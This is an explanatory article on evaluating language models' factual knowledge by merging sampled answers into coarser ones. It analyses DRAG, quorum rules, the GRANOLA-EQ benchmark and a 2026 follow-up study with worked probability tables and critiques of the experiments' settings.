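When the answers are people, they can have several properties in common. Suppose we ask a model who wrote a certain book, and it answers "Walter Scott" and "Robert Louis Stevenson". Both were Scottish and both were novelists. Neither property implies the other, so neither is more specific. The aggregator can combine them into "a Scottish novelist", which is a sensible answer, but it's unclear where it should stop, since both men were also born in Edinburgh and qualified as lawyers.

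Yona and colleagues faced this problem when they wrote coarser reference answers for their test questions. A database may record dozens of facts about a poet, and they note that the poet's shoe size is not the kind of coarse answer they want. So they used the database's short descriptions, such as "Bengali poet and dramatist", assuming that these contain the important properties. The aggregation prompt does not restrict answers to important properties.

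#### Trivial answers

If the sampled answers name different authors for a book, the answer they share may be only "a writer", which doesn't identify who wrote it. The method therefore needs a rule for which shared answers are too trivial to return. Yona and colleagues count an answer as trivial if it could be produced from the question with the name removed. For example, "Earth" is a trivial answer to "Where was [X] born?", and "a writer" is a trivial answer to "Who is the author of [X]?".

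This test works well for the extreme cases. "Europe" passes as a birthplace because many people were born elsewhere. But the model could still have guessed it correctly from the person's name.

The criterion is also hard to enforce. Yona and colleagues told the model that generated their reference answers to stop before it reached trivial ones, then removed a fixed list of words such as "person" and "university". A manual check still found "a music label" listed as an answer to which music label represents the singer Sarah Buxton.

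The prompt for merging samples doesn't include the criterion or the list. The decision about which answers are too general affects the abstention rate. If a model answers "Hamburg" and "Vienna", an aggregator that accepts continents will credit it with "Europe", while a stricter one will return IDK and the same samples will count as no knowledge.

### How the number of samples changes the answer

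For a given question and temperature, let $p$ be the share of the model's answers that fall under some node, such as "Germany". Each sample has a probability $p$ of falling under that node. Because the samples are independent, the probability that all $N$ of them do is

$$P(\text{all } N \text{ samples fall under the node}) = p^N$$

Unless $p$ is exactly 1, this shrinks towards zero as $N$ grows. A made-up example shows how quickly. Suppose a model is asked where someone was born, and its answers have these probabilities:

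| Answer | Probability |
|---|---|
| Hamburg | 0.40 |
| Berlin | 0.30 |
| Bonn | 0.25 |
| Vienna | 0.05 |

The share of German answers is 0.95. With 5 samples, the probability that all of them are German is $0.95^5$, or 0.77. With 20 samples it is $0.95^{20}$, or 0.36. Assume that the tree has cities, countries and continents, and that the aggregator makes no mistakes. The merged answer then has these probabilities:

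| Samples | A single city | Germany | Europe |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| 2 | 32% | 59% | 10% |
| 5 | 1% | 76% | 23% |
| 10 | under 0.1% | 60% | 40% |
| 20 | under 0.1% | 36% | 64% |

"Germany" is most likely with 4 samples, at 78%. With fewer samples, the merged answer is more likely to be a single city, because the samples may all name the same one. With more, Vienna is more likely to turn up at least once. The model's knowledge is the same in every row, but a tester who used 5 samples would usually report that the model knows the country, and one who used 20 would usually report that it knows only the continent.

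With 5 samples and ties broken at random, majority voting on the same distribution picks Hamburg about 47% of the time. With 20 samples, it picks Hamburg a little over 60% of the time. Berlin is close behind, so by Li and colleagues' rough test the vote would need about 135 samples to settle. Extra samples make voting more likely to pick Hamburg, a specific answer that the model gives only 40% of the time, while they push aggregation towards coarser answers.

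Temperature also affects the merged answer. If each city were a single token, lowering the temperature from 1 to 0.5 would cut Vienna's share from 5% to 0.8%, and all 20 samples would be German 85% of the time. Raising the temperature to 2 would increase Vienna's share to 12%, and all 20 samples would be German 8% of the time.

Yona and colleagues explain that higher values of $N$ and $T$ produce more varied samples and hence more merging, which favours factuality over informativeness, but they don't report the values they used. This makes their results harder to interpret, because $N$ and $T$ determine how much agreement the method requires. With 5 samples, a node that covers 87% of the model's answers has an even chance of containing all 5 samples. For the same chance, it has to cover 97% of the answers with 20 samples and 99.3% with 100.

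Requiring unanimity becomes useless with enough samples, because the softmax formula gives every token a nonzero probability. A model that knows a birthday will still occasionally write a different one, perhaps once in a million attempts, so every question would eventually end in IDK.

In practice nobody draws that many samples, and some sampling settings remove the least likely tokens. Ellinger and Groh kept only the 50 most probable tokens at each step for one of their models, but left this kind of filter off for another. The filter can change the merged answer, because it removes rare tokens that could have made one sampled answer disagree with the others.

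### Requiring most of the samples instead of all

Requiring only a quorum of the samples to agree, such as 80%, solves much of this problem. In a tree, a sample supports every node that contains it, so the answer "Bonn" counts towards Bonn, Germany and Europe. The method then returns the most specific node that meets the quorum.

Biologists have used both rules for years. *MEGAN Community Edition* (Huson, Beier and colleagues, 2016) describes software that identifies the organisms in a sample, such as one from the human gut, from fragments of their DNA. A fragment often matches known sequences from several species. By default, the software assigns it to the lowest common ancestor of all of them in the tree of life. Fragments of genes that many organisms share are therefore assigned to a high level, such as a phylum, and fragments of more distinctive genes to a genus or species. A weighted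 version gives each matching sequence a weight and chooses the lowest node that covers at least 75% of the total weight. Huson and colleagues report that this makes the assignments more specific but takes longer to run.

Ellinger and Groh applied a quorum to language models by drawing 20 samples per question at temperature 1 and taking the most specific date or place that at least 16 samples supported. If at least 16 samples had usable answers but no date or place had enough support, the result was "I don't know". If fewer than 16 had usable answers, they dropped the question. They used the results to train models to choose the right granularity themselves. For comparison, they also ran DRAG on the same 20 samples with Yona and colleagues' original prompt.

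In the made-up example, 20 samples include at least 16 German cities with probability 0.997. A single city reaches 16 only about 3 times in 10,000, so the method almost always returns "Germany". Requiring unanimity gave "Germany" only 36% of the time. The same comparison for other values of $p$ shows how forgiving the quorum is:

| Share of the model's answers under a node | All 5 samples support it | All 20 support it | At least 16 of 20 support it |
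|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | 95% | 82% | over 99.9% |
| 95% | 77% | 36% | 99.7% |
| 90% | 59% | 12% | 96% |
| 80% | 33% | 1% | 63% |
| 70% | 17% | under 0.1% | 24% |
| 60% | 8% | under 0.1% | 5% |

A quorum also makes extra samples useful, because they give a better estimate of whether the model meets the standard the tester set. With 100 samples and the same 80% requirement, a node that covers 90% of the model's answers passes 99.9% of the time, and one that covers 70% passes only about 2%. Under unanimity, adding samples makes the standard stricter.

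The quorum has to be more than half of the samples. Otherwise two separate nodes could both qualify, for example if half the samples were Hamburg and half were Vienna. With a quorum above half, any two qualifying nodes share at least one sample. In a tree, this means one node contains the other, so there is always a single most specific answer.

The disadvantage is that the merged answer can contradict some of the samples. If 4 of the 20 samples said Vienna, an 80% quorum would still return "Germany", and the result would look the same as if all 20 had named places in Germany. A tester can show the difference by reporting the share of samples that support the answer. Researchers have developed ways to set the quorum using questions with known answers. The method in *Hierarchical Selective Classification* (2024), for example, finds the threshold that should give a chosen level of accuracy.

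#### Starting from the most frequent answer

Some methods start from the model's most probable answer and move up the tree instead of searching all of it. Mortier and colleagues' method stops at the first node with enough probability. In the example, it starts at Hamburg, with 40%, and moves up to Germany, with 95%, which is the same result as before.

Searching the whole tree and climbing from the most frequent answer can give different results when that answer is an outlier. Suppose the probabilities were instead Vienna 0.40, Hamburg 0.25, Berlin 0.20 and Bonn 0.15, with a quorum of 55%. A search of the whole tree would return Germany, which covers 60% of the answers. A climb from Vienna would pass through Austria, which covers only 40%, and stop at Europe. The climb gives a coarser answer, but never one that contradicts the model's most frequent answer.

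Jiang and colleagues also start from the most frequent answer, but without a fixed tree. They group samples that have the same meaning and start a set with the largest group. A language model then repeatedly adds the groups closest in meaning until the set covers a chosen share of the samples. Finally, they prompt a model to write a claim that describes the set.

In their example, a model asked when Brexit happened answers 2020 most often, but also gives 2019 and 2016. They would add 2019 first because it is closer to 2020, even if 2016 were more common. Adding groups in order of frequency had produced sets that were hard to describe in one sentence. This approach handles dates near a boundary well, since 2019 and 2020 are neighbours despite being in different decades. But it relies on a language model to judge which answers are close, whereas a tree defines this in advance.

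### What each rule estimates

With enough samples, each rule's output is determined by a particular feature of the model's answer distribution. Let $P(a)$ be the probability that the model gives answer $a$, $P(v)$ the total probability of the answers under node $v$, and $q$ the quorum.

| Rule | What it estimates | First example | Example with Vienna at 40% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Majority voting | The answer $a$ with the highest $P(a)$ | Hamburg | Vienna |
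| Unanimity | The smallest node with $P(v) = 1$ | Europe | Europe |
| Quorum of 55% | The smallest node with $P(v) \geq 0.55$ | Germany | Germany |

Unanimity is the special case where $q = 1$. It estimates what is common to everything the model might say, so one rare answer can change it a lot. A quorum estimates the most specific answer that has enough probability. Majority voting ignores the tree and can choose an improbable answer if every other answer is even less probable.

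For testing, the quorum comes closest to measuring how precisely a model can answer, because it keeps what most samples share even when an occasional sample differs. But the merged answer isn't always consistent with the model's most frequent one. In the last column, for example, Vienna appears more often than any other city, but the merged answer is a country that doesn't contain it.

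## The 2024 experiment on 12,452 questions

An ordinary test marks "Germany" wrong when the reference answer is "Hamburg", so it can't measure how good a merged answer is. Yona and colleagues therefore built GRANOLA-EQ, a test with correct answers at several levels of detail, and used it to compare DRAG with five other methods. The name combines "granularity of labels" with EntityQuestions, the dataset they started from.

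They concluded that standard tests may underestimate what language models know, and called the size of the underestimate the "knowledge evaluation gap". Their headline figure is nearly 20 percentage points. For the one model with a full breakdown, 15 points is fairer, and some of those points may come from guessing.

### Building the test

EntityQuestions is a 2021 dataset of questions made from Wikidata facts using fixed templates. For example, Wikidata lists Voronezh as the birthplace of the Russian actor Alexander Ostuzhev, so the dataset has the question "Where was Alexander Ostuzhev born?" with the answer "Voronezh".

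The dataset covers 24 relations, such as place of birth. Yona and colleagues dropped eight whose answers were already coarse, such as the continent a place is in. Of the 16 they kept, six are about places, such as where someone was born or died. The others are about authors, founders, owners, spouses, children, performers, creators, manufacturers, record labels and places of education. None is about dates, so the experiment didn't test questions like the paper's opening example, which is when Mark Bils was born.

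They produced the coarser answers in two steps:

1. Look up the subject of the question and its answer in Wikidata, and copy the short description of each.
2. Give the question, the answer and both descriptions to PaLM 2-L, a Google language model, and ask it to list correct answers from finest to coarsest, stopping before they become trivial.

For Ostuzhev, the list was Voronezh, Voronezh Oblast, Central Russia and Russia. Some other lists were shorter:

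| Question | Original answer | Coarser answers |
|---|---|---|
| Where was Fiona Lewis born? | Westcliff-on-Sea | Essex; England |
| Who wrote *The Adding Machine*? | Elmer Rice | an American playwright; a playwright |
| Who is August von Hayek's child? | Friedrich Hayek | an economist |
| What music label represents *Courage*? | Rock Records | a Taiwanese record label |

The lookup was ambiguous about 30% of the time. For example, "Berlin" matches the German capital and places in Ohio, Massachusetts and Maryland. Yona and colleagues always took the entry with the lowest identification number. This rule found the right Berlin, but for a question about who wrote a work called *Hollywood*, it returned a description of the neighbourhood in Los Angeles.

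To catch such mistakes, they had a language model repeatedly judge whether the descriptions fitted the question, and removed 1,409 questions (9.5%) where most of the judgments were no. They also removed missing, duplicated and obviously trivial answers. The clean-up affected 2,378 rows, or 16%, and left 12,452 questions with an average of 2.9 correct answers each, including the original.

#### How good the reference answers are

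Yona and colleagues checked 124 of the questions by hand, with 358 answers between them. They found no false answers, but they did find two other kinds of error:

- In 6% of cases an answer was trivial, like the "music label" mentioned earlier.
- In 9% of cases the answers were in the wrong order. For the owner of Eccles Coliseum, a stadium, the list put "a public university" ahead of "a public university in Utah".

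The trivial answers are the more serious problem, because a model earns credit for them without knowing anything. A wrongly ordered list affects only how much credit a correct answer earns.

Ellinger and Groh later used a cleaned version of the dataset with 10,038 questions, about a fifth fewer. In *Granuscore*, Ellinger, Fichtl and colleagues (2026) point out that the answer lists follow no fixed hierarchy, because PaLM 2-L set the number of levels for each question. As a result, "England" is the second of three answers in 114 lists and the third of four in 160.

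PaLM 2-L wrote the reference answers and was also one of the two models in the experiment. This may have given it an advantage when the grader compared wording, since a model is likely to describe things the same way twice. PaLM 2-L also sometimes added levels to the reference answers from its own knowledge. For the sculptor Marcel Gaumont, who died in Paris, it listed the region Île-de-France, which the description of Paris didn't mention.

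### Scoring an answer

Call the reference answers $A_1, A_2, \dots, A_\ell$, from finest to coarsest. The grading program compares the model's reply with each of them using token F1, the measure of shared words described earlier, and counts a match if the score exceeds a threshold. Let $i^*$ be the finest level that matches. Each reply then gets two scores:

- **GRANOLA accuracy** is 1 if the reply matches at any level, and 0 otherwise.
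- **Informativeness** is $e^{-\lambda(i^*-1)}$ if the reply matches, and 0 otherwise.

The number $\lambda$ controls how quickly credit falls as answers get coarser. In one of the paper's examples, the question is where the actress Leslie Ash was born, and the correct answers are Clapham, London and England. With $\lambda = 0.3$, the possible replies score as follows:

| Reply | Standard accuracy | GRANOLA accuracy | Informativeness |
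|---|---|---|---|
| Clapham | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| London | 0 | 1 | 0.74 |
| England | 0 | 1 | 0.55 |
| Edmonton | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| I don't know | left out | left out | 0 |

Greedy decoding answered "Edmonton". If this is the Edmonton in north London, the answer implies two of the three correct answers, but the grader gave it no credit because it compares words, not places. The sampled answers were Manchester, Edmonton and London. DRAG merged them into "England", which makes sense only if Edmonton is the London district, not the Canadian city.

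Accuracy excludes abstentions, so it is selective accuracy. Informativeness counts every question but penalizes a false answer no more than "I don't know". Ellinger and Groh later added a penalty for errors.

The informativeness score counts each step down the list equally, so two answers that are both countries can score differently. "England", the third answer for Fiona Lewis, scores 0.55, while "Russia", the fourth answer for Ostuzhev, scores 0.41.

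Matching by shared words can also accept wrong answers. The paper doesn't state the threshold, but it lists "London" and "London Borough of Sutton" as a match, with an F1 of 0.40. If the threshold was that low, "a Scottish playwright" would match "an American playwright", with an F1 of 0.5, and a false nationality would count as correct. This matters most for questions about people, where the coarser answers are short descriptions that often share a word.

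### Models, methods and missing settings

Yona and colleagues tested PaLM 2-M and PaLM 2-L, the medium and large versions of a Google model from 2023. Both are long out of date, so their scores are now mainly of historical interest. The models answered closed-book, using each of these methods:

- greedy decoding
- a prompt that let the model answer or output IDK
- a similar prompt that asked for IDK if the model was "not certain of the answer"
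- a granularity prompt, which asked for an answer as detailed as the model's uncertainty allowed, or IDK
- self-consistency (majority voting)
- DRAG

They also tried taking a single random sample, but it did consistently worse than greedy decoding, so they left it out.

The paper doesn't report the number of samples, the temperature or the value of $\lambda$ used for the results, though an appendix plots the credit for $\lambda$ at 0.1, 0.3 and 1. It also doesn't name the model used as the aggregator. If PaLM 2-L merged PaLM 2-M's answers, some of the smaller model's apparent knowledge could have come from the larger one.

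Someone repeating the experiment would have to choose all of these settings, and could get quite different results without making a mistake.

### PaLM 2-M: fewer errors and slightly fewer exact answers

For PaLM 2-M, Yona and colleagues broke the replies down by the level they matched:

| Outcome | Greedy | IDK prompt | Granularity prompt | DRAG |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong | 50% | 37% | 36% | 35% |
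| "I don't know" | none | 20% | 21% | 7% |
| Correct at the finest level | 43% | 37% | 36% | 38% |
| Correct but coarser | about 7% | about 6% | about 7% | 20% |

For the first three methods, the last row is 100% minus the other outcomes. The paper's caption gives 5% for greedy decoding, so these small figures are approximate. The published text also includes older results for the same model, which appear in the January 2024 preprint by Yona and colleagues and in which greedy decoding is wrong 42% of the time.

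DRAG and the two prompts all cut the share of wrong answers to about 36%. The prompts did this mostly by abstaining on a fifth of the questions, whereas DRAG abstained on 7% and gave a correct but coarse answer to 20%. If a coarse answer such as "England" is useful to the user, DRAG is clearly the best of the three.

But DRAG also reduced the share of exact answers from 43% to 38%, as the unanimity rule predicts. If a test accepted only the most specific answer, DRAG would appear to have made the model slightly worse.

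#### Three ways to calculate the gap

The figure of nearly 20 points depends on which questions count and which answers are compared. The breakdown for PaLM 2-M allows three calculations:

| Comparison | Lower score | Higher score | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| DRAG's answers under both grading rules, without abstentions | 41% | 62% | 21 points |
| Greedy under standard grading against DRAG under GRANOLA grading, without abstentions | 43% | 62% | 19 points |
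| The same comparison over all questions | 43% | 58% | 15 points |

Yona and colleagues measure the gap by grading the same answers both ways, as in the top row. They report a gap of about 5 points for methods without aggregation and nearly 20 with it. The larger gap shows that DRAG gives many more coarse answers. It doesn't measure how much knowledge DRAG uncovered, though, because greedy decoding may have exactly answered some of the questions that DRAG answered coarsely.

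The bottom row suits that purpose better. It compares the score from an ordinary test with the share of all questions on which DRAG was right at some level. About 7 of the 15 points come from grading the greedy answers more generously, which takes no extra samples, and DRAG adds the other 8.

The paper also says that the granularity prompt produces a large gap, as DRAG does, but the breakdown for PaLM 2-M doesn't support this. With the prompt, the model gave correct coarse answers to about 7% of questions, no more than with greedy decoding. Even when abstentions are excluded, the gap is only about 9 points. For this model, asking for a suitable level of detail mainly led to more abstention.

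Self-consistency would be the most useful comparison, because it differs from DRAG only in the merging, but Yona and colleagues plot its results on charts without giving the numbers.

#### Whether DRAG was more informative

Yona and colleagues report that DRAG improved informativeness as well as accuracy. The breakdown gives a rough way to check how much this depends on $\lambda$. Suppose that all of greedy decoding's coarse answers matched at the second level, and that DRAG's 20% consisted of 12% at the second level and 8% at the third. The chart gives this split for DRAG, but its 8% includes any matches below the third level. The average informativeness is then:

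| $\lambda$ | Value of a second-level answer | Greedy | DRAG |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.90 | 0.49 | 0.55 |
| 0.3 | 0.74 | 0.48 | 0.51 |
| 1 | 0.37 | 0.46 | 0.43 |

The two methods do equally well when a second-level answer is worth about half as much as an exact one. DRAG does better if coarse answers keep more of their value than that, and worse if they keep less. Whether "London" is worth half as much as "Clapham" depends on why someone is asking, so the claim that DRAG is more informative means little without a stated value of $\lambda$.

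### PaLM 2-L: rare subjects and a check on the grading

With greedy decoding, PaLM 2-L matched the original answer on 49.5% of questions and only a coarser one on another 5.6%, for a GRANOLA accuracy of 55.1%. The gap between the two grading rules was again small because the model nearly always gave a detailed answer, right or wrong.

#### Accuracy on rare subjects

Yona and colleagues also sorted the questions by how well known their subjects were, measured by Wikipedia page views, and divided them into groups of equal size. DRAG's standard accuracy fell steeply as the subjects became more obscure, but its GRANOLA accuracy levelled off. With greedy decoding, GRANOLA accuracy didn't level off in the same way.

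They concluded that models do know something about very rare subjects, but in less detail. This is plausible, because a model may have read only one passing mention of an obscure Russian actor, enough to learn the country but not the city. If they are right, testing only for the city can't distinguish a model that knows a little about the actor from one that knows nothing.

The plateau has at least two other possible explanations. First, accuracy excludes abstentions, so if DRAG abstained more often on obscure subjects, the remaining questions about them would be the easier ones. A chart of abstentions by popularity would show whether this happened. Second, the model may have guessed, which is harder to rule out because a person's name can suggest a country regardless of how many views their page gets. If many of the correct coarse answers were guesses, accuracy should level off at roughly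 the rate at which guesses succeed.

#### Checking a similarity score

Writing several reference answers for each question takes work, so Yona and colleagues checked whether a tester could keep a single reference answer and give partial credit for similar ones. They used BLEURT, a program trained to score how similar two texts are in meaning. The method could work if BLEURT gave "London" a fairly high score against "Clapham".

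They ran it on the greedy answers from PaLM 2-L:

| Answer | Share of questions | Average BLEURT score |
|---|---|---|
| Matches the original answer | 49.5% | 0.83 |
| Matches only a coarser answer | 5.6% | 0.28 |
| Matches none | 44.9% | 0.26 |

BLEURT barely distinguished correct coarse answers from wrong ones. For example, the writer Tilly Armstrong died in Carshalton, in south London. The model answered "London", and BLEURT scored it 0.05. BLEURT seems to lack, or at least not use, the geographical knowledge needed for the comparison.

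This is a good reason to write coarser reference answers instead of relying on BLEURT, but another option is to use a language model as the grader. One that has learned where Carshalton is could grade "London" as correct but incomplete. Some of the newer tests described earlier already use graders with a label for such answers.

### Do models know more than standard tests show?

Standard tests clearly miss some of what models know. They give no credit for "England" when the reference is "Clapham", and some models that answer "England" must know that the person was born in England. The experiment also shows that sampling can produce correct answers that greedy decoding misses. For PaLM 2-M, the share of questions with a correct answer at some level of specificity rose from 50% to 58%.

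The size of the effect is much less certain. Loose word matching could have inflated it, as could an aggregator that could answer some of the questions itself. The trivial reference answers would also have inflated it, but they made up only 6% of cases, so they can't explain a gap of 15 or 20 points by themselves.

The experiment also lacked a baseline that made the greedy answer less specific. If the grader had replaced "Edmonton" with "England", greedy decoding would have been right about Leslie Ash without any further samples. Wrong greedy answers can therefore contain correct information, and greedy decoding's small gap means only that the model didn't state that information separately. Without the baseline, nobody can tell how much of DRAG's advantage comes from comparing samples and how much comes from giving vaguer answers. Ellinger and Groh included a baseline of this kind in 2026.

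The choice of questions also limits the result. A coarser answer about a place usually answers part of the question, as "England" tells us roughly where someone was born, but a coarser answer about a person often gives a different fact. For example, "an economist" gives the occupation of August von Hayek's child but doesn't identify the child. Yona and colleagues plot the results for each relation separately and note that some gain much more than others, which a single average doesn't show.

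### Guessing from a name

The most important objection, which Yona and colleagues raise themselves, is that a model can guess "Russia" from a Russian-sounding name. They note that guessing affects all tests of factual knowledge, but affects theirs more because coarse answers are easier to guess.

Sampling several answers doesn't show whether a model knows about a person or is guessing from the name. Suppose a model knows only someone's name, and its samples are Moscow, Kazan and Saint Petersburg. DRAG merges them into "Russia", as it would if the model had learned the country and forgotten the city. The samples agree on the country because the same name prompted all of them, so their agreement isn't evidence that the model has read about the person.

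A program can get some questions right without using any clues. Ellinger and colleagues found that "England" appears 487 times among the reference answers. Their cleaned version of the dataset has about 4,150 questions on places and education. If nearly all of the 487 belong to those questions, a program that always answered "England" would be right on about 12% of them. A model that used the names could presumably do much better.

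To guess from a name, the model has to know which names are Russian, but it doesn't need to know anything about the person in the question. Yona and colleagues suggest that telling such a guess from knowledge of the person may require asking the model for its reasoning or evidence, and that the answer depends partly on how one defines knowledge. A model asked for evidence, however, can invent a convincing source for a guess.

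#### What a control would need

A tester could estimate how often guesses succeed by inventing people with names similar to the real ones. For Alexander Ostuzhev, the tester might ask where "Dmitri Ostuzhev" was born, tell the model to guess if necessary, and merge the samples as usual. If the model gives the real person's country just as often for the invented names as for the real ones, its correct answers are no evidence that it knows anything about those people. The tester would have to check that the invented names don't belong to real people, and the same control would be harder to design for questions about authors and owners, where the clue is a book's title or a building's name.

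Once the tester has a guess rate, a standard correction applies. Let $k$ be the share of questions to which the model knows the answer at a given level, and $g$ the chance that it guesses correctly when it doesn't know. The expected accuracy is

$$a = k + (1 - k)g$$

which rearranges to

$$k = \frac{a - g}{1 - g}$$

If a model names the right country 80% of the time and guesses from names alone succeed 60% of the time, it knows the country for half of the people. The formula assumes that the model either knows or guesses, and that guessing is equally easy for the people it knows and the people it doesn't. Both assumptions are rough, since famous people, for example, may have more recognisable names.

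The tester would also need to sort both correct and wrong answers by level of detail and report the accuracy at each level. The 2024 breakdown sorts only the correct ones. With DRAG, 20% of PaLM 2-M's answers were correct but coarse and 35% were wrong, and the wrong ones include both cities and countries. If all the wrong answers were coarse, only 36% of the coarse answers (20 out of 55) were right, and guessing from names might well match that. If the wrong answers were all detailed, every coarse answer was right, and guessing would be a poor explanation.

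Ellinger and Groh later compared model answers with generic ones such as "an author". This is a useful check against trivial answers, but it doesn't control for guessing from names, because a generic answer doesn't depend on the name.

Correcting for guessing would hardly change standard accuracy, because the chance of guessing a city is small. It would lower GRANOLA accuracy more, since that also counts countries and occupations, which are easier to guess. The knowledge evaluation gap would therefore shrink.

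## A 2026 test on four newer models

In November 2026, Ellinger and Groh tested whether merging samples does better than making a single answer vaguer, which the 2024 experiment couldn't show. They used four newer models and a score that subtracts a point for each wrong answer. DRAG improved on the single greedy answer in six of eight cases. It beat cutting every answer to the same level of detail in only four, one of them by half a point.

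The main aim of the 2026 study was to train models to choose a suitable level of detail in a single reply, using merged samples as the training examples. Yona and colleagues had suggested such training in 2024. Even without the training, the merged samples show how specific each model's shared answers are and how often those answers are false.

### Famous people, dates and places

The dataset, called Vital Persons, covers 1,640 people from a Wikipedia list of important biographies. The questions ask when and where each person was born or died, and the reference answers come from Wikidata. Unlike GRANOLA-EQ, it tests dates. Ellinger and Groh set aside a tenth of the people for testing, and their percentages correspond to 318 questions about dates and 254 about places. Everyone on the list is famous, so the results provide little evidence about the obscure subjects for which the 2024 paper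 reported a plateau in accuracy.

The four models are LFM2.5-1.2B from Liquid AI, Ministral 3 3B from Mistral, Qwen3.5-9B from Alibaba and Gemma 4 31B from Google. The last number in each name is the model's size in billions of parameters, the values that training adjusts. All four are open models and much smaller than the leading commercial ones. They answered without a separate reasoning stage.

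For DRAG, each model merged its own 20 samples. In 2024, a larger model might have added its own knowledge during the merge, which could not happen here. But because the models did their own merging, this test also measures how well a small model can follow the merging instructions.

### A score that penalises errors

The 2024 informativeness score was 0 for both a false answer and "I don't know". Ellinger and Groh's score, which they call utility, is −1 for a false answer and 0 for an abstention. For a correct answer, it is between 0 and 1, depending on how far the answer narrows down the possibilities.

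For dates, they assume that the answer could lie anywhere in a span of 1,000 years. If a correct answer leaves a period of $w$ years, it earns

$$G = \frac{\ln(1000/w)}{\ln(1000 \times 365)}$$

The denominator is the value for a single day, so an exact date scores 1. A year scores $6.91/12.81$, or 0.54. Each tenfold narrowing adds 0.18, so a century scores 0.18 and a decade 0.36.

The penalty determines when an answer is worth giving. An answer that is right with probability $p$ has an expected score of $pG - (1-p)$, which beats abstention only if $p$ exceeds $1/(1+G)$:

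| Correct answer | Years left | Score | Chance of being right needed to beat "I don't know" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Day | 1/365 | 1.00 | 50% |
| Month | 1/12 | 0.73 | 58% |
| Year | 1 | 0.54 | 65% |
| Decade | 10 | 0.36 | 74% |
| Century | 100 | 0.18 | 85% |

For Mark Bils, any of ChatGPT's three full dates would score −1, and the merged "1958" would score 0.54. Answers that give only a century and are right 80% of the time would lose points on average.

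For places, the score depends on how many of the dataset's 1,092 cities fit the answer. A continent scores 0.18, a country 0.50, a region 0.80 and a city 1.

The scoring penalizes all errors equally, so a date that is one day off scores as badly as one in the wrong century. The 1,000-year span also makes it easy for coarse answers about famous people to score well, since many readers could guess the century of a well-known scientist or film star without knowing anything else about them.

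### What DRAG gained

Here are the average utilities, multiplied by 100. The granularity prompt told the model to give a broader answer when it was unsure of the details. The "best fixed level" column gives the utility of greedy answers cut to a single level of detail, and the last column gives the utility of models after training on merged samples.

| Model and subject | Greedy | Granularity prompt | DRAG | Best fixed level | Trained |
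|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LFM, dates | −73.5 | −74.4 | −35.8 | 3.4 | 3.5 |
| LFM, places | −34.1 | −33.5 | −34.7 | −7.8 | 9.5 |
| Ministral, dates | −23.8 | −20.4 | −32.6 | 15.0 | 29.6 |
| Ministral, places | −12.0 | −25.2 | 16.6 | −4.0 | 4.8 |
| Qwen, dates | 20.0 | 21.6 | 36.1 | 29.3 | 37.5 |
| Qwen, places | −19.3 | −17.3 | 18.0 | −7.8 | 12.5 |
| Gemma, dates | −2.6 | 7.4 | 20.0 | 29.9 | 15.5 |
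| Gemma, places | 19.2 | 33.0 | 19.7 | 19.2 | 16.5 |

Qwen benefited most clearly from DRAG. Its utility rose by 16 points on dates and 37 on places, and the share of questions it answered correctly rose from 61% to 71% on dates and from 40% to 54% on places. Ministral's utility rose by 29 points on places but fell by 9 on dates, where its accuracy dropped from 38% to 23%.

The half-point changes for LFM and Gemma on places are too small to mean anything. Ellinger and Groh give no margins of error for comparing DRAG with greedy decoding, but those for their other comparisons are mostly between 7 and 15 points either way.

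The granularity prompt changed utility by less than 4 points in five of the eight cases. It lowered Ministral's score on places by 13 points, but raised Gemma's by 10 on dates and 14 on places, where its score of 33 was the best of any method. The prompt needs one reply instead of 20 samples and a merge, so it is probably the first method to try on a larger model.

### When the model can't do the merging

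LFM gained 38 points on dates, but its accuracy fell from 14% to 9%, so the gain isn't evidence that DRAG uncovered knowledge. With so few correct answers, an average score of −36 means about 37–45% of the answers were wrong and roughly half of the questions got no answer.

Some of these may have been failed merges. Ellinger and Groh inspected LFM's output and found that it sometimes repeated parts of the prompt instead of combining the samples. Their grading instructions class irrelevant or unintelligible text as "no answer", which scores zero, so a failed merge can score higher than the false date it replaced. But if the repeated text contained a date, such as the "1937" in the prompt's worked example, it would usually count as an error.

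Ministral's loss on dates also looks like a failure of merging. To prepare training data, Ellinger and Groh used a program to merge samples under their 16-of-20 quorum. On 314 separate date questions, the program produced a usable answer from Ministral's samples for 89%, and those answers scored an average of 45. Even if the other 11% had all scored −100, the overall average would have been about 29, compared with −33 for DRAG on the test questions.

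The questions were different, and DRAG requires all the samples to agree rather than 16 of them. But applying the stricter rule correctly would make answers coarser or turn them into abstentions, without making true answers false. Ministral's samples evidently contained more correct information than Ministral could extract from them.

A tester can avoid this problem for dates by merging with a program, but merging places and people takes outside knowledge.

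### One level of detail for every question

If a model's full dates are often wrong but its years are usually right, a tester could delete the day and month from every greedy answer. This takes no extra samples and no judgement about individual questions. Ellinger and Groh tried each level of detail and reported the one with the highest utility on the test set. For dates, this was the century for LFM and the year for the other three models. For places, it was the city for Gemma and the country for the others.

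Cutting Ministral's dates to the year raised its accuracy from 38% to 75%. Much of the knowledge that ordinary grading misses was therefore already in the greedy answers, which often had the right year but the wrong day or month.

However, greater accuracy doesn't always mean much higher utility. LFM got the century right 87% of the time, but its utility was only 3.4, because each correct answer added 0.18 and the 12% that were wrong cancelled most of the gain.

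DRAG should do better than a fixed level if it correctly identifies which questions a model can answer precisely. It did better by 7 points on Qwen's dates, 26 on Qwen's places and 21 on Ministral's places. The fixed level did better by 10 points on Gemma's dates, and by much more wherever merging had failed. This comparison slightly favours the fixed level, since Ellinger and Groh chose it after seeing the test results. Choosing a level for each question can therefore improve on a fixed level, but only if the aggregator works.

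### Countries the model never named

Replacing "Munich" with "Germany" can credit the model with a fact it never stated, unlike cutting a date to its year. Ellinger and Groh used a small language model to find the places in each answer, then a program to look them up in Wikidata and add the region, country and continent. The fixed level and the training examples both use these additions. If 16 samples name different French towns, the shared answer is "France", even if the model has never learned that some of those towns are in France.

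DRAG doesn't include this help, because the model itself has to recognise that the towns are in France. That makes it a fairer test of what the model knows, but it also mixes two kinds of knowledge. A merge may fail because the model knew nothing consistent about the person, or because it didn't know where the towns were. A tester could separate these by asking the model which country each town is in and crediting it only with countries it can name.

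The lookup also makes mistakes, since many places share a name. After reviewing the results, Ellinger and Groh made corrections affecting 442 answers. These mostly helped the untrained models, and they reversed the ranking for Gemma, whose greedy answers about places now score slightly higher before training than after. In a later check of 25 answers about places, the whole process was correct for 21. A check of 25 answers about dates found no mistakes, so the date results are more trustworthy.

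### Training on answers that the samples share

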